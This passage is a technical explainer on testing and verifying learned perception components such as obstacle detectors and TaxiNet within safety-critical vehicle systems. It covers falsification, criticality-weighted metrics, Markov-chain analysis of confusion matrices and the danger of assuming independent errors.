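| Closed-loop tests of the whole car | Repeat every test in which the detector can affect the result |

With a language model, developers have also tuned the prompt to the old version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined what happens when they switch to a newer model and leave the prompt unchanged. For nearly all the model families, the number of cases that the old model got right and the newer one got wrong was much higher with one prompt than with another.

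Closed-loop tests take the most resources. Developers can start with the scenarios that the old system passed by the smallest margin and those that resemble cases the new detector handles worse than the old one. This order finds problems sooner, but the remaining tests are still needed because the new detector may lead the car into situations that the old one never reached.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a staged procedure for replacing a component, with compatibility checks, sandbox trials, shadow deployment, controlled activation, monitoring and a way to return to the old version. In shadow deployment, the new component processes live inputs under real operating conditions, but the test is still open-loop because the old component stays in control.

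## Which component errors matter to the system?

A component error matters if it changes whether the system meets its requirement, and many errors don't. An emergency braking system can still keep the vehicle at a safe distance when its obstacle detector misses a car parked on the other side of the road, or misses a vehicle ahead in one image but finds it in the next. An ordinary error rate counts these misses the same as one that causes a crash.

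Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to work backward from the system requirement to the situations in which an error could cause a violation, and test the component there. The other is to keep an ordinary test set and weight each error by its likely consequences.

### Working backward from the braking requirement

Suppose the car in the braking example also has a radar that triggers full braking when an obstacle is 30 metres away, whatever the detector reports. The detector can trigger braking earlier, at up to 40 metres. As before, the car must stay more than 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop from speed *v*.

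With a perfect detector, braking starts at 40 metres. The car meets the requirement if 40 − *v*²/16 > 5, which is true at speeds below about 23.7 metres per second. With a detector that misses everything, braking starts at 30 metres, and the limit drops to 20 metres per second.

| Speed (metres per second) | Perfect detector | Detector that misses everything | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Requirement met | Requirement met | Missed obstacles cannot cause a violation |
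| 20 to 23.7 | Requirement met | Requirement violated | The outcome depends on the detector |
| Above 23.7 | Requirement violated | Requirement violated | A better detector of this range cannot help |

Engineers therefore need to test for misses only in the middle row, and only on images of obstacles between 30 and 40 metres away. At 22 metres per second, the car needs 30.25 metres to stop, so braking must start more than 35.25 metres from the obstacle. With ten images a second, successive images show the obstacle at 40, 37.8, 35.6 and 33.4 metres. The detector can miss it in the first two but must find it in the third. Engineers can check this requirement on stored images, and unlike a threshold of 99 per cent accuracy, it is based on when the car must brake.

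### Compositional falsification

*Falsification* is a search for an input that makes a system violate its requirement. Dreossi and colleagues automated the reasoning above in a method they call *compositional falsification*:

1. Simulate the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right. Vary only the simple inputs, such as the car's starting speed and distance, and record which runs meet the requirement.
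2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Find the inputs for which the requirement holds in step 1 but fails in step 2. These form the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Generate images that match situations in this region, run the real classifier on them, and collect its mistakes.
5. Put each mistake back into the full simulation to see whether it causes a violation. If none does, narrow the region and search again until time runs out.

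The first two steps need no images and the fourth needs no driving simulation, so no step requires searching every combination of image and driving situation.

A computer also needs the requirement in an exact form. Dreossi and colleagues use *signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. The braking requirement becomes

G<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> (dist(*t*) > 5),

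where G means "at every moment" and the run lasts from time 0 to time *T*. Each run also gets a *robustness* score, which for this formula is the smallest value of dist(*t*) − 5 during the run. A car that stops 15 metres from the obstacle scores 10, and one that stops 3 metres away scores −2. A negative score means a violation. Because the score also shows how close a safe run came to a violation, a search program can keep changing the inputs in whichever direction lowers it.

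### What the searches found

In the first experiment, a simulated car approached a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 40 miles per hour. The car's radar worked up to 30 metres, and an image classifier covered anything farther away. The car had to avoid a collision.

The researchers tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on a large public collection of labelled photographs. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road, using 1,000 combinations of the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. These combinations were spread more evenly than random choices would be. AlexNet made more mistakes than Inception-v3 and did worse when the car was in the middle of the road than when it was in a lane.

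They then returned some of AlexNet's mistakes to the simulation.

| Starting speed (miles per hour) | Starting distance (metres) | Robustness | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Yes |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Yes |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Yes |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | No |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | No |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | No |

The scores are distances in metres. The large negative values suggest that the simulated car kept going past the point of impact. In the 27-mile-per-hour case, the researchers moved the other vehicle to the right of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it, and changed nothing else. The score rose to 9.09, so the misclassification had caused the collision.

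Inception-v3 misclassified one picture of a car 4.9 metres away, though it classified similar pictures correctly. In an ordinary component test, this would be an alarming failure because the car is so close. The error made no difference to this system because the radar handles everything within 30 metres.

The second experiment used a Udacity driving simulator in which the car had to brake for cows. The researchers trained a small network on 800 road images, and it classified 95 per cent of another 200 correctly. They varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of failures and an isolated one. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision. They did not use the two imaginary classifiers in this experiment, so only the first experiment tests the region of uncertainty. Neither experiment compares the method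 with a direct search of the whole system, so the results show that the method can find violations but not how much time it saves.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

A search that finds no violation may have missed one between its samples, just as a detector that makes no errors on a test set may still have a low but nonzero error rate. Spreading the samples evenly makes a miss less likely, but a small enough region of failures can still lie between them.

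The search also covers only the parameters somebody chose to vary, so the method assumes that these include the changes that matter. Varying position, distance and brightness on one desert road will not reveal that a classifier fails in rain or on vehicles towing a trailer. The method also assumes that the generated pictures resemble what the camera would record, and it needs a known link between each picture and the physical situation. Dreossi and colleagues wrote this link by hand, with 0.2 on the distance scale standing for 40 metres.

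A less obvious assumption is that the worst case is a classifier that is always wrong. This is reasonable for a brake that any detection can trigger. But the software in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so a classifier that alternated between right and wrong could do more harm than one that was consistently wrong. In a system like that, the region of uncertainty may leave out dangerous inputs.

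Dreossi and colleagues say their method cannot be expected to prove such systems correct. They suggest that a similar division of labour could support a proof if engineers could verify both simplified systems and cover the whole region of uncertainty.

Researchers from the same Berkeley group later helped build two tools that make these searches easier to set up. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with random elements. A tester can ask for a pedestrian 30 to 40 metres ahead and within 2 metres of the kerb, and Scenic generates scenes that fit. VerifAI runs such scenes in a simulator, checks each run against a requirement and searches for violations. Because the simulator produces the images, testers no longer have to link pictures to distances by hand, but they still decide what can vary. ScenicProver adds statistical verification to Scenic.

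### Weighting each missed object

Falsification requires a simulation of the system, which a developer comparing detectors on a stored test set may not have. Weighted measures use only the positions and speeds recorded with the test images. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a criticality between 0 and 1, based on three quantities:

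- *d*, its distance from the car now
- *r*, how close it will come if both keep their present speed and direction
- *t*, the time until it is closest

Each quantity has a limit, *D*, *R* or *T*, beyond which it adds nothing. The scores are

κ_d = 1 − (*d*/*D*)², κ_r = 1 − (*r*/*R*)², κ_t = 1 − (*t*/*T*)²,

with negative values set to 0. The criticality is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and two pedestrians are standing 4 metres to the side of its path, one 10 metres ahead and the other 40 metres ahead. With limits of 50 metres, 5 metres and 4 seconds, the scores are as follows.

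| Pedestrian | κ_d | κ_r | κ_t | Criticality κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres ahead | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 40 metres ahead | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.586 |

A detector that finds only one of the two pedestrians has a recall of 50 per cent, whichever one it finds. *Safety-weighted recall* instead divides the total criticality of the objects found by the total criticality of all the objects. If the detector measures position and speed exactly, its safety-weighted recall is 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.586) = 63 per cent when it finds only the near pedestrian and 37 per cent when it finds only the far one.

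The formula can overstate how critical a distant pedestrian is. If the far pedestrian stands directly in the car's path, *r* is 0, so κ_r and the criticality are both 1, whatever the distance. But at this speed the car needs only about 6 metres to stop, so the detector still has more than three seconds to find that person.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring a missed object by the braking it would require. For a stationary pedestrian in the car's path, the required braking is the square of the car's speed divided by twice the distance left after the reaction time. With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian 10 metres ahead requires braking at 7.1 metres per second squared, which the paper classes as "imminent". The one 40 metres ahead requires 1.4,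 which it classes as "safe". The score for the whole miss is the highest value reached while the object stays undetected.

Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 per cent of errors, including false alarms, fell below their thresholds for critical errors. The share above the thresholds probably still overstates the danger, because the calculation ignores lanes. In one dataset, about 90 per cent of the missed cars rated critical were outside the test vehicle's path, often by more than 20 metres. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine, not to replace closed-loop tests.

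### Does the weighting change which detector looks best?

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on recorded drives, counting only cars and trying 1,500 combinations of the three limits. A detection counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the true position. When that distance was half a metre, the weighted ranking of the detectors differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations. When it was 4 metres, the rankings differed in 1,425.

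Many of these ranking changes were among nearly tied detectors. In one example, the detector with the best ordinary average precision led another by 0.722 to 0.717 but trailed it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted version. The two weakest detectors in that example, which used only cameras, were far behind on both measures. The study included no driving, so it doesn't show which ranking better predicts collisions.

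Other measures also account for the harm that a collision would cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) describes a metric that lowers a detector's score according to the worst collision that a missed object could lead to. In one recorded scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, but its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist at risk of a fatal collision.

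*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025), a successor by some of the same researchers, multiplies an object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision. It estimates severity with formulas fitted to accident records, which for a pedestrian use the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The worst miss in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times as much, so that many good detections cannot hide a fatal mistake. The measure also includes errors in lane detection, because a car that misjudges its lane may also misjudge which objects are in its way.

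In one simulated scene, a car approached from the left and the detector never found it. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars drew closer. The safety calculation works as intended, but Gamerdinger and colleagues chose scenarios that ended in accidents and used artificial detectors whose errors they could control. The results therefore don't show that a detector with a higher safety score will have fewer accidents.

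### Measuring the effect on a planner

Developers can feed the detector's output to a planner and see what changes, instead of writing a formula for what matters. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. Given a map and the surrounding objects, the network predicts how likely the car is to be at each position over the next 4 seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their score, the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), adds up the differences between the two predictions, using a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

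Suppose, in a simplified case, that the planner has two options and, given the true objects, assigns a probability of 90 per cent to driving on and 10 per cent to stopping. If the detector misses a parked car and the probabilities don't change, the score is 0. If it reports a vehicle that isn't there and the probabilities swap, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76.

Philion and colleagues found that PKL rose more when they removed nearby or fast-moving vehicles, although nobody had programmed it to give these vehicles more weight. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score ranked in opposite order of danger, and 79 per cent of 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. These responses are evidence about people's intuitions, and some comments suggested that respondents hadn't fully understood the task.

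An error can change a car's plan a great deal and still do little harm. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a car that makes a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there. In another case, an error moves the path only slightly, and the car hits a real cone. Li and Yang therefore score errors using the values that a planner assigns to its options. The score is the largest amount by which an error reduces the best action's advantage over any alternative. They also asked ten drivers which scenario was worse in each of 258 pairs. Where PKL and Li and Yang's score ranked a pair differently, the drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score 61 per cent of the time.

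Li and Yang's most useful example is a car travelling at 14 metres per second that limits its braking for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop. PKL and a distance-weighted score both penalise a missed obstacle more the closer it is. Li and Yang's score penalises a miss most at 30 metres, where the car could only just have stopped in time if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even with a perfect detector, so in compositional falsification this case is outside the region of uncertainty.

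The nearer miss can still do harm. With no delay, braking at 4 metres per second squared over 20 metres would cut the impact speed from 14 to 6 metres per second, which could save a life. So whether a miss at 20 metres matters depends on whether the requirement is to avoid collisions or to limit injuries.

### Is the score about the detector or the planner?

The main objection to planner-based scores is that the same detector, tested on the same images, can get a different score when the planner changes. A poor planner may also hide a detector's faults. For example, if the planner ignores people on the pavement, failing to detect them does not lower the detector's score.

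Li and Yang reply that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, and their example supports them. A second car that can brake harder stops in about 20 metres, so the distance at which a miss matters most differs between the two cars. Li and Yang accept that developers must first verify the planner thoroughly and should compare scores only if the same planner produced them. Their reply works for a company that builds both the detector and the planner, but is less helpful to a supplier who sells one detector to many carmakers. Rosenblum acknowledged the same difficulty for off-the-shelf software.

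Formulas such as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's need no planner, but they rely on assumptions about driving, for example that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction. Someone also has to choose the limits.

The closed-loop study by Schreier and colleagues, which put 16 detectors into one driving system, offers some evidence on which approach works better. They measured how far detection errors moved the planned path, though they did not test PKL. This distance had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary average precision. Giving more weight to nearby objects when calculating average precision raised its correlation to 0.955, the highest in the study, but with 16 detectors the improvement could be due to chance. The weighting also lowered the correlation with the overall driving score, which Schreier and colleagues attribute to its favouring defensive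 cars that complete less of their route.

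## Can component error rates be turned into a probability of system failure?

A weighted score helps developers rank detectors, but it doesn't give the probability that a car will hit something. Engineers can calculate that probability from measured error rates if they also have a model of how the rest of the system responds to each error. Most of these calculations assume that the component's errors are independent, and the result can be wrong by a factor of tens of millions if they aren't.

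### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A *confusion matrix* is a table of how often a classifier reports each true class as each possible class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine it with a controller to calculate the probability that a car behaves correctly. In their example, the car approaches a stretch of pavement with a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. It must stop at a fixed point just before the pavement if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. They use this illustrative matrix:

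| Classifier's report | Pedestrian present | Object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

A *Markov chain* is a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the car's position and speed. To build the chain, an algorithm looks up what the controller would do in each state after each of the three possible reports, and adds the probability of that report to the probability of the move it causes. A *model checker*, a program that analyses such chains, then adds up the probabilities of all the paths through the chain that meet the requirement.

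In a version small enough to work out by hand, the road is divided into cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it travels per step. The speed can change by at most 1 per step and cannot exceed 2. The controller slows the car to speed 1 for an object, speeds it up if there is nothing, and brakes for a pedestrian so that the car stops at the right point. A pedestrian is present, and the car starts at speed 2, three cells before the stopping point.

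| State | Report | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells away, speed 2 | Pedestrian or object | 12/15 | 1 cell away, speed 1 |
| 3 cells away, speed 2 | Nothing | 3/15 | 1 cell away, speed 2 |
| 1 cell away, speed 1 | Pedestrian | 10/15 | Stopped at the right point |
| 1 cell away, speed 1 | Object or nothing | 5/15 | Fails to stop |
| 1 cell away, speed 2 | Any | 1 | Fails to stop |

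Only one route meets the requirement, so the probability of meeting it is 12/15 × 10/15 = 0.53. Mistaking the pedestrian for an object does no harm in the first step, because the car slows down either way, but the same mistake in the second step makes the car drive past.

In the full example, a car that starts at speed 10 needs nine reports of a pedestrian or object, followed by one of a pedestrian. The probability of this sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895. Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

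### The effect of precision and recall

A classifier's *recall* for pedestrians is the share of pedestrians it labels as pedestrians. Its *precision* is the share of its pedestrian labels that are correct. Developers can usually raise one only by lowering the other.

Badithela and colleagues construct a matrix from any pair of values. With a pedestrian present and a recall of *r*, the classifier reports a pedestrian with probability *r* and divides its mistakes equally between "object" and "nothing". In the small version, the car therefore stops correctly with probability

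(*r* + (1 − *r*)/2) × *r* = *r*(1 + *r*)/2.

When an object is present, a classifier with precision *p* wrongly reports a pedestrian with probability *r*(1/*p* − 1)/2. The same two-step calculation gives these results.

| Recall | Precision | Car stops for a pedestrian | Car does not stop for an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 48.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 85.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 98.5% | 71.4% |

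The full example, with a top speed of 5, shows the same trends. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall, but here that makes the car stop unnecessarily more often. Badithela and colleagues conclude that developers cannot meet all the requirements by maximising precision or recall alone. Developers can use the calculation to choose a balance between the two based on how it affects the car's behaviour.

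Speed also matters, because a slow car has more chances to recover from a mistake and would need several wrong reports of "nothing" in a row to reach a dangerous speed. But the example uses the same matrix at every distance, which assumes the classifier recognises a pedestrian 50 cells away as reliably as one in the next cell.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a real neural network. The network, TaxiNet, is part of an experimental system that Boeing is developing to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and a controller then steers the aircraft. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees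 away from it, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a larger angle.

The researchers divided the distances into five zones and the angles into three so they could treat TaxiNet as a classifier. They then ran it on 11,108 labelled images. The results for the angle were as follows.

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
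| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet recognises a left heading far better than a right one, perhaps because of the camera's position. The analysis replaces the camera and the network with the percentages in this matrix and a similar one for distance. The rest of the Markov chain consists of the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves.

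The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The published code of the chain gives a probability of about 0.91 per cent that it leaves the taxiway within three control steps. Nearly all of this comes from one sequence of events:

1. TaxiNet misjudges the aircraft's position or heading, and the controller steers right (26.6 per cent).
2. The aircraft is now to the right of the centre line and pointing right. TaxiNet misjudges again, and the controller holds this course instead of steering back (19.9 per cent).
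3. The same thing happens farther to the right, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway (17.2 per cent).

The product is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The aircraft can exceed the 35-degree limit after only two wrong turns, and the probability that it does so within two steps is about 0.98 per cent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a *run-time guard*, a set of rules that uses TaxiNet's internal activity to reject images the network is likely to misread. The guard accepts 82.1 per cent of images. After a rejection, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. On the accepted images, TaxiNet's accuracy rises only slightly, from 62 to 66 per cent for distance and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. But the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps drops from 0.91 to 0.40 per cent, and the probability of exceeding the angle limit within two steps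 drops from 0.98 to 0.43 per cent. These probabilities fall more sharply because a failure takes several mistakes in a row, so small reductions in the probability of each mistake multiply.

The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will record in use, and that conditions will not change. It also treats errors in distance and heading as unrelated, although both come from the same image. The researchers left a comparison with hardware simulations for later, so the study has not confirmed the calculated probabilities.

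In the 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responds to the worry about unrepresentative images by saying that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a sensible minimum, and a system that leaves the taxiway within three steps in almost one of every hundred attempts does not meet it. Another answer is to avoid error probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this by deriving a contract for TaxiNet from the system's requirements.

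### When the error rates are uncertain

A measured error rate is an estimate, and a calculation that treats it as exact can be badly wrong. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* with an emergency brake in the CARLA driving simulator. The car starts at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a stationary vehicle, and must stay more than 5 metres away. It brakes only while a neural network, YOLO11, detects the vehicle.

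To measure the detection rate at each distance, the researchers recorded 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave them 181,000 results. They then let the car brake for itself in another 500 runs, and it crashed in 330. The true crash probability is therefore very likely between 62 and 70 per cent.

They first calculated this probability using the method Badithela and two colleagues proposed in 2023, with a separate detection rate for each range of distances. The calculated values never included the true one, however wide they made the ranges.

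Part of the problem is that a detection rate averages over everything in its range. In a test with an artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues set the probability of detection at *x* metres to

1 / (1 + *e*^(0.1(*x* − 35))).

This rate is 62 per cent at 30 metres and 38 per cent at 40 metres. A single rate for the whole range would be about 50 per cent, which is too low for the near end and too high for the far end, where early braking would help most.

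Their own method replaces each rate with an interval, in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into ranges.
2. For each range, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate, which is wider when there are fewer images.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, find how much it rises or falls within each range, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

Between 30 and 40 metres, with enough images to make the confidence interval negligible, the result is 50 ± 24 per cent. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest crash probabilities that these intervals allow. For YOLO11, the true crash probability fell between those two values at every width the researchers tried.

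With wide ranges, a correct interval may be too wide to be useful, but narrower ranges contain fewer images each, which widens the confidence intervals. The method also assumes that the fitted curve captures how detection varies and that the results are independent. Independence is doubtful because the 181,000 images come from 500 approaches to the same red car.

### Replacing perception in a simulator

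A Markov chain suits a controller with a few simple rules. The planner of a self-driving car is too complicated for that, but developers can run it in a simulator with a *perception error model* in place of the sensors and perception software. This model receives the true positions of the objects around the car and returns a list of them with errors. To build one, developers run the real perception software on labelled recordings and fit the model to its errors. The simulator then doesn't have to generate camera images or laser scans, which take a lot of computing power to produce and may not be realistic.

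Many developers still give planners perfect information in tests. *Patronus* (2026) tests a planner that reads exact positions from the simulator, even for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. Its developers describe the scores as an upper bound and plan to add noise and occlusion.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built error models for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 recorded scenes in the nuScenes dataset and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, they fitted a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed. The probability of detecting an object depends on whether the software has just detected or missed it.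 Other parameters describe errors in the position of detected objects. Where a zone had little data, the fit relied more on neighbouring zones.

The researchers made one model for a front camera, one for a laser scanner and one for all the sensors together. They ran Apollo's planner 500 times with each model in each of three scenarios. They considered a distance of less than 1 metre to be as serious as a collision.

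| Scenario | Camera: runs closer than 1 metre | Laser scanner | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slow vehicle is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not predict a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this difference. The combined scenario was safer than the one with only the pedestrian because the planner drove more slowly when there were two obstacles.

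No failures in 500 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, by the same calculation as for a clean test set. That bound applies only to the simulated car. The error model never adds an object that isn't there, for example, so it cannot make the car brake needlessly.

### Do error models behave like the real detector?

Piazzoni and colleagues argue that an error model is valid only if the vehicle behaves with the model as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests, which they did not run.

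Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues made a partial check in *EMPERROR* (2024), which a robotics journal accepted in 2025. They trained a neural network to imitate the errors of three detectors on nuScenes. They then gave a planner either the real detections or the imitated ones and counted how often its planned path for the next 3 seconds would hit something.

| Detector | Collision rate, real detections | Collision rate, imitated errors | Collision rate, worst plausible errors |
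|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The first two columns agree closely, which is encouraging. But similar averages don't show that the collisions happen in the same scenes, and the test was open-loop. It also imitated only the most likely errors for each scene, and the probability of failure depends on unlikely errors too.

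For the last column, the researchers searched for the most harmful errors that were still plausible under their model. These errors raised the collision rate by up to 85 per cent, although they were no larger than the detector's typical errors. The search shows which errors the planner is vulnerable to, but not how often the detector will make them.

Hanselmann and colleagues also found that earlier error models, which disturb each object separately, miss error patterns that involve several objects. For example, a real detector may misjudge the direction of a row of parked cars all at once, or report the same car twice at different distances.

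Researchers have also used simulated perception on real machines. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a robot boat that collects floating waste. In some field trials, the researchers bypassed the boat's detector and gave the controller computed targets. These trials test the controller in real wind and water without the detector's errors, so they complement a simulation that includes those errors. They do not show whether the simulated errors match the detector's actual errors.

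### Five misses in a row

Suppose the obstacle detector in the original braking example, without the radar, misses 1 per cent of images. If it misses the first five images, braking starts at 30 metres instead of 40 and the car stops exactly 5 metres from the obstacle, which narrowly violates the requirement. The probability of a violation is therefore the probability of at least five misses in a row, which depends on how the misses are related.

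| Relation between misses | Calculation | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰, or one approach in 10 billion |
| Each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9 | 0.01 × 0.9⁴ | 0.66%, or one approach in 152 |
| The detector misses all five images or none | 0.01 | 1%, or one approach in 100 |

All three detectors would get the same score on a set of stored images. The independent case is the least realistic, because whatever hid the obstacle in one image, such as glare or an unusual shape, will probably still be there in the next.

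Simulated driving experiments support the point that the length of runs of misses matters more than the overall miss rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) had a simulated car running Apollo follow another vehicle to a red light, while a two-state Markov chain determined when Apollo could detect that vehicle. They separately varied the detection rate (the share of time the vehicle was detectable) and the average length of the gaps in detection. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but not beyond that. Gap length had a much larger effect, and when the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

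Short gaps can still be harmful. In another scenario, the software detected a crossing pedestrian in every image but sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened about half the time, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues designed this test to reproduce the failure in the Tempe crash.

Assuming independence can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten acceptable reports in a row to stop correctly, which has a probability of 0.09 if the reports are independent. If the classifier instead gave the same report every time, the car would stop correctly whenever that report was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 0.67. Grouping the same number of mistakes into fewer drives makes failure less likely when one mistake is enough to cause it, but more likely when it takes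 several in a row. Engineers therefore cannot correct for the independence assumption by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

TaxiNet fails only after several mistakes, and its calculated failure probabilities are probably too low because they treat those mistakes as independent. A patch of skid marks that causes one misreading may well cause the next two. The run-time guard has the same problem. If its rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the system would almost never have to give up. But in glare, the guard might reject all ten images.

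### Data that would reveal the correlation

A shuffled set of stored images contains no information about runs of misses. To measure them, testers need image sequences labelled as often as the system makes decisions based on its detections. The nuScenes dataset is labelled only twice a second, so testers cannot use an error model fitted to those labels to tell whether a detector that processes ten images a second misses the same object in five images in a row.

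With suitable sequences, a simple first check is to count how often one miss immediately follows another. If a detector misses 100 of 10,000 consecutive images and the misses are independent, about one of them should be followed by another. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, there should be about 90 such pairs. A short recording is enough to distinguish these cases.

Estimating the probability of a long run takes far more data, because each approach counts as only one observation. Testers would need about 3,000 independent approaches with no run of five misses at the critical distance to support a claim that such runs occur in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches. This figure comes from the 3/*n* bound for test sets with no failures.

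A two-state chain fitted to these sequences is better than assuming independence, but it bases each image's error probability only on the result for the previous image. A cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as fog or low sun, can produce longer runs of errors than the chain predicts.

### How averages hide rare conditions

Suppose that low sun affects 1 per cent of approaches. The detector misses 90 per cent of images in low sun and 0.1 per cent otherwise. Its average miss rate is

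0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01,

the same 1 per cent as before. Even if the misses are independent within each condition, the probability of five in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.006, about 59 million times the figure that the average suggests. Practically all the violations happen in low sun. If the test set contained no such images, the measured miss rate would be 0.1 per cent and the calculated probability of a violation would be 10⁻¹⁵.

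Developers can account for a known condition by measuring a separate confusion matrix for it, then either weighting the results by how often the condition occurs or chaining the results for successive stretches of a journey. Pasareanu recommends collecting enough examples of each rare condition (stratified sampling) and using run-time guards that detect unfamiliar images. The separate matrices and the sampling work only for conditions that someone has thought of. An unlabelled condition may still show up in sequence data as runs of misses longer than the fitted model predicts.

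## Can a learned component be given a contract and tested against it?

Engineers can give a learned component a contract if the contract limits the component's errors instead of defining the right answer for every image. For example, when an aircraft is 3 metres left of a centre line, engineers can calculate which wrong answers from the network the controller would tolerate, then test whether the network's answers stay within that range. Such tests show only that the contract holds with some probability, which weakens any proof that relies on it.

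### Deriving the contract without the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues worked out a contract for TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, without using the network at all:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a state machine, and check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. If it doesn't, the fault lies outside the network.
2. Let the estimates take any value, and mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error.
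3. Work backward. If the system can move from a state to an error without a new estimate, mark that state too, because the network has no chance to prevent the error.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state, and allow all others.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, which serves as condition A in the assume-guarantee rule. The modelled aircraft stays safe with any network that satisfies this assumption and can become unsafe with any other.

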